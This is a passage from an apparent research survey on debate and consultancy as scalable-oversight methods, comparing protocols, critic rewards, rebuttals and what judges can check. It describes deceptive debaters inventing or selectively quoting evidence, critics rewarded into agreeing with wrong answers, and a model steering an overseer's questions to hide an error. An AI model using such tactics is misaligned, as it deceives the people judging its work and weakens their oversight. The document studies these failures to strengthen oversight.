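| Assigned consultancy | Defends a given answer | None |
| Open consultancy | Defends the answer it chooses | None |
| Assigned debate | Defends a given answer | Defends the other answer |
| Open debate | Defends the answer it chooses | Must oppose it |
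| Debate with a free critic | Defends the answer it chooses | May agree or disagree |

Assigning sides ensures that the judge hears a case for each answer, but it requires models trained to be truthful to argue for falsehoods. The 2026 study of human judges required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted its assigned side, in case the debaters drifted towards the same position and expressed it in different words.

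#### The case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argues that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that chooses its own side. He considers a consultant that may be trying to deceive people but was rewarded in training for convincing the judge. If it is easier to argue convincingly for the truth, even this consultant will learn to choose the true answer.

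Suppose the best argument for the right answer makes a judge 90% confident in it, while the best argument for the wrong answer makes the judge only 70% confident. In assigned consultancy, the judge accepts whichever answer it hears defended, so it is right half the time. In open consultancy, an expert rewarded in proportion to the judge's confidence always chooses the right answer, because 90% confidence brings a larger reward than 70%. Users can then adopt the expert's choice without running the judge.

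If the two numbers were reversed, the expert would always choose the wrong answer, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger replies that someone who knew they were facing such a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

He also describes cases in which open consultancy does better than debate. In one, the judge understands only quotations in Spanish, and the expert doesn't know this. In a debate, the judge has to guess whenever the decisive passage is in English, so its accuracy is close to 50% if most passages are in English. In open consultancy, the expert always chooses the right answer because the judge might be able to read the passage. Open consultancy also lets the expert work through a long calculation before committing to an answer. An expert with an assigned side has less reason to show an honest calculation, since half the time the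 result would support its opponent.

One researcher who had used the 50/50 design replied that it makes supervision methods easier to compare, because a judge who always agrees with the consultant then scores only 50%. This researcher thought open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate, in which the model learns to give the answer it can best defend. Roger accepted that debate used as a training reward would share the benefits of open consultancy.

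Another commenter objected that the protocol affects how convincing an argument is. A skilled expert could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a layperson might accept whichever one they saw. In a debate, the two sides can attack each other's proofs, and the judge has to choose between them. Roger agreed that such interactions often matter and that debate will probably work better than open consultancy for very capable AIs. It is unclear on which tasks this starts to matter.

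#### How the baseline changes the measured benefit

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate by selecting the existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Those answers were right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed ones and 71% of multimodal ones.

In open consultancy, the judge tended to agree with the consultant whether or not it was right. With an opponent, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. On extractive tasks, accuracy was higher in open consultancy than with an opponent.

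The same opponent can look helpful or harmful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge who hears only the proposer accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. When an opponent also speaks, the judge accepts 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

| Share of the proposer's answers that are right | Accuracy without an opponent | Accuracy with an opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
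| 50% | 52.5% | 67.5% | +15 points |
| 80% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| 88% | 84.8% | 80.8% | −4 points |

In general, if *s* is the share of right answers, *G* the increase in the rate at which the judge rejects wrong answers and *L* the fall in the rate at which it accepts right ones, then the opponent changes accuracy by

$$(1-s)G - sL$$

Assigned consultancy fixes *s* at 50%, which gives the opponent many wrong answers to expose, while open consultancy uses the proposer's actual success rate. In the last row, adopting the proposer's answer without a judge would give 88% accuracy, more than either protocol. But if the verdicts serve as training rewards, the most important change may be that the share of wrong answers accepted falls from 90% to 50% in every row.

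Real results won't follow the formula exactly, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder than average. Kenton and colleagues think this explains why judges rejected fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for a designer deciding whether to add an opponent to a system that already chooses its own answers. Assigned consultancy is more useful for estimating what might happen if the proposer tried to deceive the judge.

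### If the critic may agree

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic decided whether to agree with the proposer's answer before either made a speech, so it became an opponent only when it disagreed. Even so, in the experiments where the critic helped, it cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with open consultancy, and it hardly changed the share of right answers the judge rejected.

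A free critic can catch errors it recognises and can explain. When Elasky and colleagues' critics were wrong, they had usually agreed with a wrong answer rather than invented an objection to a right one. In the experiments where the critic helped, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's own. A mistake that the proposer and critic share is therefore likely to get past the judge, who hears two models supporting it.

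Requiring one debater to oppose the other can help with some of these shared mistakes. In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, both debaters were copies of one model, and the opponent had to argue against the answer the model preferred. When that answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice than in open consultancy. If the second copy had been free to agree, it would probably have endorsed the mistake.

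The critic's reward also matters when the critic knows an answer is wrong but doubts it can convince the judge. Suppose a proposer gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If the critic agrees with an answer, the judge rejects it 5% of the time, whether right or wrong. If the critic objects, the judge rejects 40% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones.

A critic that is rewarded whenever the verdict matches its own position will agree with every answer, including those it knows to be wrong, because agreeing wins 95% of the time and objecting wins at most 40%. A critic that must oppose will object to every answer. A designer could instead let the critic concede in return for a quarter of the reward for winning. The critic would then concede when the answer is right, because objecting would win only 15% of the time, and object when the answer is wrong.

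| Critic's position | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must oppose | 68 | 8 | 76% |
| Rewarded when the verdict matches its position | 76 | 1 | 77% |
| Paid a quarter of a win for conceding | 76 | 8 | 84% |

Letting the critic concede is harmless in this example only if the reward for conceding is smaller than the critic's expected reward for attacking a wrong answer and larger than its expected reward for attacking a right one. No reward for conceding meets both conditions if the critic can attack right and wrong answers equally well. These calculations assume that the critic cares about its reward. Roger points out that giving two AIs opposite sides doesn't guarantee that they will want to beat each other.

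### Where an opponent has helped

Elasky and colleagues' critic improved on open consultancy in three of their five pairings of debaters and judges, even though the judge could see the whole problem.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
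| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the other two, they were about equally good. In all five, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

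The critic helped less when the judge was stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, the critic's advantage fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The new judge did about as well with the critic as the original judge had, but much better with the proposer alone. The critic's advantage also depends on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, the original judge did better with the proposer alone than it had before, and the critic's advantage was 7.3 points.

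The judge must also check what the critic says. With gpt-oss, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, but in only 16% to 31% of the correct debate verdicts. In debate, it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. Both unsuccessful pairings had this problem and a critic with no advantage over its judge, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more. With only five pairings, other differences between the models could also explain the pattern.

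Some judges may be too weak to benefit from a dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with a format in which the two models try to resolve their disagreement and reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the collaborative format did 6.3% better than debate on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to check a consensus than to decide between two skilled advocates. But if both models are wrong in the same way, or are trying to get the judge to accept a false answer, the collaborative format gives neither a reason to object.

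An opponent has therefore been most useful when it knew or noticed something the judge had missed but could check. It has added little when the judge was as capable as the debaters, when the judge couldn't follow the dispute, or when the proposer was bad at defending wrong answers. The last case is a poor reason to remove the opponent, since a proposer trained to win the judge's verdicts might become good at defending wrong answers.

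## Whether rebuttals can be skipped

A critic can give the judge a good reason to reject an answer, but it can also give a bad one. Alice's passport objection in the holiday debate was a bad one, and Bob could answer it only because he had another turn. But rebuttals are expensive. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a full debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $1.55 per problem, compared with $0.76 when the judge read a single critique.

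### Critiques, replies and extra rounds

In the notation introduced earlier, AB is an answer and a critique, and ABA adds the proposer's reply. Anything beyond that is an extra round. An experiment that compares AB with ABAB can't separate the effect of the reply from that of the extra round, because AB lacks both.

In some debates with assigned answers, each debater writes an opening case for its own answer without seeing the other's, so the openings contain no criticism. Each debater's second speech is then its first critique, even if the researchers call it a rebuttal.

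The order of speaking also determines who can answer whom. When debaters speak in turn, the second can answer the first in the same round, whereas simultaneous speeches can't be answered until the next round. Elasky and colleagues combined the two orders. The critic read the answer before taking its position, and then both debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously in each of two rounds.

### One critique compared with a full debate

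Elasky and colleagues tested the rebuttals by showing the judge only the problem, the proposer's answer and the critic's first assessment. They compared these verdicts with the same judge's verdicts on the same answers after a full debate.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from one critique | Gain from full debate | Same verdict in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +18.5 points | +14.0 points | 96.3% |
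| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +17.7 | +14.0 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +14.0 | +15.7 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | −1.6 | +1.4 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | +2.3 | −0.2 | 86.6% |

The gains are in macro-F1. The first column compares the critique with showing the judge the answer alone, and the second repeats the earlier comparison between full debate and consultancy. The baselines differ, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the effect of the rebuttals.

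In the three pairings where the critic helped, rebuttals made no statistically significant difference to macro-F1. In the first pairing, macro-F1 was 0.846 after one critique and 0.833 after a full debate.

One programming problem shows how a single critique can be enough when the proposer has no honest reply. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected *s* as too small only if it was less than *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that three nodes can't give a total below 5, the judge tried a total of 3 itself, saw that the program would wrongly attempt it, and rejected the answer.

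#### Whether the judge checks the critique

The critic helped only the judges that checked what it said. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review the judges' reasoning and record how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking:

| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
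| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges in the last two pairings checked more after a full debate than after one critique, so the later speeches may have prompted them to look again. The rise from 25% to 53% is larger than the margins of error of 10 to 13 points on each figure. However, the extra checking didn't improve the verdicts overall, and no human verified the reviewer's labels.

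A later speech can also contain the decisive objection and still have no effect. In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic raised this case in its final speech. The judge wrote a table of checks that assumed the program had a special rule for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

#### How far the result can be trusted

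The judge's prompt affected how much debate helped, as the earlier comparison with consultancy showed, but it had little effect on the difference between one critique and a full debate. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's macro-F1 was 0.847 with either one critique or a full debate. The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss's macro-F1 from 0.769 to 0.707 with one critique and from 0.787 to 0.732 with a full debate.

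The logic results come from only 120 problems. With Gemini, the rebuttals changed one verdict, which is compatible with a true rate of changed verdicts of up to about 4.6%.

### What a reply could have corrected

The proposer's reply is most useful when the critic has attacked a right answer. Elasky and colleagues' critics did this in only 0.8% to 1.7% of the logic problems and 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems. With Gemini, it happened in one of the 120 logic problems, so even a perfect reply could have corrected at most one verdict caused by a false objection.

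The critics' more common mistake was agreeing with a wrong answer, which happened in 7% to 20% of the problems. A proposer that believes its own answer won't correct that mistake in a reply. A second look might have helped the critic, but the rules didn't let debaters change sides during a debate. The experiment therefore gave rebuttals few chances to help.

The weakest pairing, with Qwen3-4B as the judge, had the most false objections. There the rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance. With rebuttals, the judge rejected about 39 fewer right answers (down from 11.4% of all problems to 7.5%) but accepted about 37 more wrong ones (up from 11.1% to 14.9%).

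Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the false positive rate, which matters most when verdicts serve as training rewards, rose from about 32% to 43%. The replies seem to have made this judge more favourable to the proposer without helping it tell good replies from bad ones.

A correct reply doesn't always end the dispute either. In another programming problem, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge that doesn't trace the program itself then has to choose between two confident accounts.

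### The null results of 2022

Before these experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had tested short written debates on human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they gave the judges one argument for the right answer to a question about a long text and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate.

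An obvious objection was that the opening arguments had not been rebutted. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to produce counter-arguments, using quotations from the text, for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges gave one verdict after reading the opening arguments and another after reading the counter-arguments. For comparison, they also judged questions with the quotations but without the arguments. With or without the arguments, they could consult the text and had five minutes for each verdict.

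The experimenters used two scoring schemes. Under the first, abstaining was the better choice when confidence was below 60%. Under the second, the threshold was 75%. The table gives the percentage of all verdicts that were correct, counting abstentions as incorrect.

| Scoring and material | First verdict | Second verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, quotations only | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| 60%, quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
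| 75%, quotations only | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 75%, quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% |

In the last row, accuracy rose by 4.1 points after judges read the counter-arguments. But it also rose by 3.4 points when judges read none, so the counter-arguments can account for little of the improvement. When Parrish and colleagues excluded abstentions, they found no significant effect of the arguments, the second verdict or the scoring scheme.

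In these debates, the counter-argument was the first speech that criticised the other side. The 2022 result therefore means that the first critique failed, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that the first critique helped and later speeches added nothing.

There are several possible explanations for the difference:

- **The judges already had the evidence.** They could consult the text, and the comparison group saw the quotations too. An earlier experiment had shown that quotations help, so the arguments had to add something beyond the evidence itself. Michael and colleagues' judges, who did better with debate than with consultancy in 2023, couldn't open the story.
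- **The objections were hard to check.** One question was about an alien ship that had to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. A counter-argument claimed that "context clues" made the masters likely bounty hunters. A judge can look for bounty hunters in the story and find none, but this doesn't settle who the masters are. A bug in a program can be settled by tracing one input.
- **The wrong side argued well.** Reviewers gave the average argument on each side more than 7 out of 10. The writers also earned a larger bonus when they persuaded a judge to choose a wrong answer.
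- **There was little real exchange.** The writers attacked arguments that other people had already written, and nobody replied to the attacks.

The first explanation can't be enough on its own, because the judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings could also see everything. The second explanation fits both results better, but none of these experiments varied only how easy an objection was to check.

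### Whether extra rounds help

Debates between models have given a similar result when their length varied. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate with models trained for one-turn debates and models trained for two-turn debates. In the one-turn version, the debaters could not respond to each other directly.

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a system that decides whether a chatbot's response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the chatbot's safeguards, is harmful. A critic points out possible harms, a defender disputes them and a judge scores the response. The researchers varied the number of debate rounds from zero to five and measured the system's agreement with human labels using Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is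 no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Rounds | κ | Cost per response, in hundredths of a cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 4.66 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the improvement, and agreement levelled off after the third. Lin and colleagues attribute the slight fall after that to noise and accumulating errors. But their debates could stop early if both sides agreed on the level of risk or began repeating themselves. Allowing a fourth round added only 0.23 to the cost, compared with 0.73 for the second, which suggests that most debates never reached it. The last two rows therefore provide little evidence of how a debate goes when it actually lasts five rounds.

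Each round included the critic and the defender, so even the one-round debates contained a reply. The study therefore measures the value of extra rounds and can't show whether the first reply was necessary. Qwen3-14B played all three roles, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. The right answer was a human rating of harm, on which people can reasonably disagree, rather than a definite result such as whether a program passes its tests.

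### What theory says about order and length

#### Speaking in turn

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) uses a small model to show how the order of speaking affects the number of wrong verdicts. In a version of one of its examples, Nora argues that a news channel has better programmes than a sports channel, and Sam argues the opposite. For each weekday, an expert has written a report that favours one channel. The better channel is the one that at least three of the five reports favour. Nora and Sam know all the reports, but the listener has time to hear only two. The debaters can't misquote a report, and each can quote only those that favour their own channel.

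The five reports can come out in 32 ways. Suppose only Nora speaks and wins if she can quote any two favourable reports. The listener then makes 10 mistakes, one for each case in which exactly two reports favour news. A better rule requires two reports from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday's and Friday's. Nora can always meet this requirement when at least three reports favour news, but she can also meet it in four of the cases where exactly two do. Those four mistakes are the fewest possible under any one-speaker rule.

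If Nora quotes one report and Sam then answers with one, the best rule makes three mistakes:

| Nora quotes | Sam wins if he can quote |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

If only Monday's and Wednesday's reports favour news, Sam can answer Monday with Tuesday and Wednesday with Thursday, so he rightly wins. If Tuesday's report also favours news, Nora quotes Monday and Sam has no valid answer, so she rightly wins. The rule gives the wrong verdict when only Monday's and Tuesday's reports favour news, or only Wednesday's and Thursday's, because Nora then wins with two reports. It also gives the wrong verdict when Monday's, Wednesday's and Friday's reports favour news, because Sam can answer each of them.

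Sam's reply carries more information than the report he quotes. If he answers Monday with Thursday, the listener can infer that he couldn't quote Tuesday. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better answer to Tuesday in a similar debate, about 69% chose Wednesday, although both days were equally informative.

If Nora and Sam speak simultaneously, the best rule makes five mistakes on average. Under one such rule, Sam wins if he names a day next to Nora's, with Friday counting as next to Monday. When only Monday and Tuesday favour news, Sam needs to name Friday if Nora names Monday, and Wednesday if she names Tuesday. He could always win if he heard her first, but here he has to guess which day she will name, so the wrong side wins half the time.

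Letting Sam answer helps only if he has to follow a suitable rule. If he has to answer with a day from the same part of the week, Monday to Wednesday or Thursday to Friday, the listener makes seven mistakes, more than when hearing only Nora.

In a challenge, Nora lists three days that she says favour news, and Sam wins if he can show that one of them doesn't. This kind of exchange needs no rebuttal, because Nora has committed herself to specific claims that a single report can refute. The critique in the tree problem worked in much the same way.

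#### Running out of time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies how long a debate must be. In its model, each statement reveals one fact, the debaters can't lie, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly. If the answer depends on at most *N* facts, *N* rounds are enough for the truth to win, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without help from its opponent.

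With fewer rounds, the error can be very large. Suppose the question is whether two hidden coins show the same face, and each debater may make only one statement. The honest debater reveals that the first coin shows heads, and its opponent says something irrelevant. The judge still assigns a 50% probability to a match. With a second round, the honest debater could reveal the other coin and settle the question.

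The judge can be almost certain of a wrong verdict. Suppose a machine fails only when two rare faults are both present, and it has both. If the honest debater has time to reveal only one, the judge will still think the other very unlikely and conclude that the machine is safe.

In this model, a debater never does worse by speaking second, because it can hear its opponent's statement before choosing its own. Kovařík and Carey therefore pick the first speaker at random. If debates end with the critique, the critic always has this advantage.

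The coin example depends on how many facts a debater can present, and a longer first speech could include both coins. A reply is needed when the honest debater can't know in advance which facts will matter. Bob can't anticipate every objection to Bali, but he can answer the one about the passport once Alice has made it.

### When one critique is enough

A designer has good grounds for skipping rebuttals when all of the following hold:

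- The critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.
- The judge checks the critic's objections.
- The critic seldom attacks right answers.
- The debaters haven't been trained to win, and each verdict is used once as a label.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) recommends testing the first two on a small sample of problems with known answers before using debate on a new kind of task. The same sample would show how often the critic attacks right answers. It should also show the false positive rate with and without rebuttals, since the Qwen3-4B results show that this rate can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same.

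The last condition is necessary because training could change how often critics raise false objections. In the strongest Qwen pairing, the critic attacked about 34 of roughly 719 right answers. A critic rewarded only for defeating the proposer would have a reason to attack all of them and would learn which false objections the judge believes. Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether later speeches are useful during training.

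## What the judge can see, check and ask

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critique helped only the judges that checked it. A judge's access determines what it can check. A designer can decide separately whether to let the judge read the source, confirm that a quotation is genuine, test a claim independently of the debaters, or question them.

### What each right prevents

Suppose two debaters argue about why a starship captain in a short story turned back. He turned back because the ship didn't have enough fuel, but the dishonest debater says he lost his nerve. The story gives the amount of fuel on board and the length of the journey. It also contains the sentence "His hands were shaking", and the reader learns in the next sentence that the heating had failed.

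| If the judge can't | the dishonest debater can |
|---|---|
| confirm quotations | invent a line in which the captain admits that he is afraid |
| read the story | quote the sentence about his hands and leave out the one about the heating |
| test claims | say that the listed fuel was enough, if the judge can't do the calculation itself |
| ask questions | avoid saying whether "lost his nerve" means that he was frightened or that fear made him turn back |

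An opponent can make up for some of these gaps. If the judge can't read the story, the honest debater can quote the sentence about the heating. But if the judge can't confirm quotations either, the dishonest debater can claim the sentence is invented, and the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. How much an opponent helps therefore depends on whether the judge can tell real evidence from false evidence.

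The judge doesn't need all four rights over everything. If it can read the whole story, it can check quotations itself, so quote-checking software only saves time. In the theoretical protocols, the judge reads only the one step the critic disputes, but it must be able to check that step without relying on either debater.

### A story that only the debaters could read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested how well judges do when they can confirm quotations but can't read the source. The questions were about science fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The experimenters used only questions that every reader given unlimited time had answered correctly.

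In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo defended opposite answers over three rounds, writing simultaneously in speeches of up to 150 words. Software compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the experimenters told judges to trust only the verified ones. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned answer in speeches of up to 300 words, so the judge could get as much text as in a debate. In both formats, the model wrote 16 drafts of each speech and another model picked the most persuasive.

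The experimenters selected the 21 human judges from 30 trainees. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test.

| What the judge had | Human accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | At least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

The human figures for the question alone and for the whole story come from other sets of questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable, and human judges were significantly more accurate with debate, both when they could ask questions (p = 0.048) and when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001).

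Khan and colleagues also read every session in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often overlooking one that would have settled the question.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Selecting the most persuasive drafts helped the side with the right answer more in debates. In consultancy it helped the wrong answer more, perhaps because the models already defended right answers well and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Debaters with the wrong answer tended to concede, so the experimenters had to choose questions and prompts that discouraged this. The results may therefore not apply to a debater that is determined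 to deceive.

#### What the quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues also gave model judges debates with either the quotations or the rest of the argument removed. Judges did worse without the quotations, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best with the quotations alone, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side on balance. The experimenters kept those words because people find bare quotations hard to follow.

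Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire during the trials, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. Some model judges gave weight to quotations labelled as unverified, despite the instruction not to. A designer could avoid this by having the software delete unverified quotations before the judge sees them.

Verification doesn't stop a debater from quoting selectively, since "His hands were shaking" would pass the check. In about a quarter of the failed debates, the right answer was also hard to support with quotations. For example, a reader might have to infer why the captain turned back because no line in the story gives the reason.

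#### Why the gain may not carry over

Khan and colleagues measured how much of the missing accuracy a protocol recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the protocol} - \text{accuracy with the question alone}}{\text{accuracy with the whole story} - \text{accuracy with the question alone}}$$

For model judges in debate, this is (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 63%. The debaters' quotations gave the judges much of what they would have learned from reading the story.

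If the judge can already read the whole source, its accuracy with the question alone equals its accuracy with the source, so the denominator is zero and there is no gap for quotations to close. Debate could then help only by improving how the judge reasons about what it sees. That would mean raising accuracy above the figure in the last row of the table, and nothing in this experiment shows that debate can do that.

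When judges could see everything, debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at finding errors. A critic that only quotes passages would add little in that case.

A judge may have access to a source but not enough time to read it all. If a judge has five minutes with a thousand-page file, a debater who points to the right page gives it something close to new information. Khan and colleagues' result is more relevant to such a judge than to one who has read the file.

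### Whether a judge needs to ask questions

A judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards the points it doubts most. Questions also plausibly explain why debate succeeded in 2023 after failing in 2022. Judges in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues took part in the debates, whereas judges in the two earlier studies read arguments that others had already written.

Khan and colleagues compared two forms of debate. In static debate, the judge read a finished transcript. In interactive debate, the judge could comment after a round, ask for clarification or question either debater, and both debaters saw what the judge wrote. Human judges were equally accurate in both forms.

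Judges who asked nothing did just as well, which counts against the idea that the judges' questions explained the earlier success. The hidden story and the verified quotations are the more likely explanation. But 47 questions are too few to rule out a small benefit from asking, and the debates had only three rounds, which gave judges about two chances to intervene.

On a larger set of 400 story questions, interactive debate, in which the judge can question the debaters, lowered the accuracy of every model judge that Khan and colleagues tested. However, GPT-4-Turbo asked all the judge's questions. The other models judged the resulting transcripts, so the experiment measured how reading answers to another judge's questions affected them.

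The lack of benefit may be partly because an opponent already asks for what the judge needs. Judges' unanswered concerns contributed to only 5% of failed debates. A question can also help the dishonest debater by revealing what the judge doubts. For example, if the judge asks whether the captain had ever been a coward before, the debater knows which passages to look for.

The judge's questions may matter more when the wording is ambiguous than when evidence is missing. But the debater who answers them has seen the rest of the debate, unlike an isolated copy under cross-examination. Letting judges interact with the debaters also wasn't enough to make the 2019 free-text debates reliable.

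### Questions when there is no opponent

If the model has no opponent, the judge has to look for errors itself. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a person can safely accept a model's claim after questioning only that model.

In one example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. An organiser who asks whether Lee can attend both and compares the two entries will easily see the conflict. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule, but before accepting it, the organiser needs to know how much a passed check proves.

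A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. The organiser can meet this condition by listing every requirement in advance, drawing one at random and comparing it with records that the model can't change. Asking the model to explain an entry may suggest what to check next, but the explanation is not evidence.

#### How many checks are enough

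Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and violates one of them. A random check misses the violation 95% of the time. To bring the chance of accepting the schedule down to 5%, the organiser needs 59 checks:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would leave no doubt. Random questions save work only if each one is likely to expose a false claim.

Some mathematical claims have this property. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. If the claimed product is wrong, the check detects the error at least half the time. Five checks, each with a new random column, reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 1 in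 32.

People also make mistakes while checking. Let *q* be the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest probability that the person executes it correctly. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q)$$

With Freivalds' check and a person who is right 90% of the time, the chance that a false claim passes one check is at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The chance that it passes five is now slightly more than 5%, so meeting a 5% limit takes six checks. But even if the model answers every question properly, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of passing all six. Asking more questions to catch false claims therefore also causes more rejections of true ones.

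Splitting the work can still help if the smaller checks are much easier. In a worked example with matrices, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares five small checks with one direct multiplication that takes the same total effort:

| | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target | At most 5% | At least 90% |
| Five small checks | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |
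| One direct multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |

The small checks meet both targets, but the direct multiplication misses the first. These figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If the direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its chance of accepting a false claim falls to 3.4%, and it also meets both targets.

#### When the model steers the questions

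A person's follow-up questions may depend on what the model mentions. A model can hide Lee's conflict by describing the catering in a suspicious way, so that the organiser uses up their questions on lunch. To prevent this, the analysis has the person decide beforehand how often to ask a random question from the full list. If the organiser does so half the time, the guaranteed chance of finding a violation in each round is half what it would be with random questions alone. The organiser can use the other half to ask about whatever looks suspicious.

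These theorems hold whatever strategy the model uses, but only if somebody can supply the values of *q* and *c*. For the question of why a captain turned back, nobody has a complete list of requirements or knows how often a wrong answer fails them. The researchers tested the idea by having one model question another on difficult exam questions. The answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so these tests don't measure how reliably a person would check.

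#### Whether questions can replace the opponent

The judge's questions should matter more in consultancy than in debate, because consultancy has no opponent to bring out missing evidence. Consistent with this, when Khan and colleagues extended the sessions beyond three rounds, model judges became more accurate in consultancy but not in debate. They suspect that the extra questions made the judge less willing to go along with the consultant.

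But questions alone have been a poor substitute for an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people who could question the consultant didn't become more accurate, while the accuracy of people who only read debate transcripts rose by 16 points.

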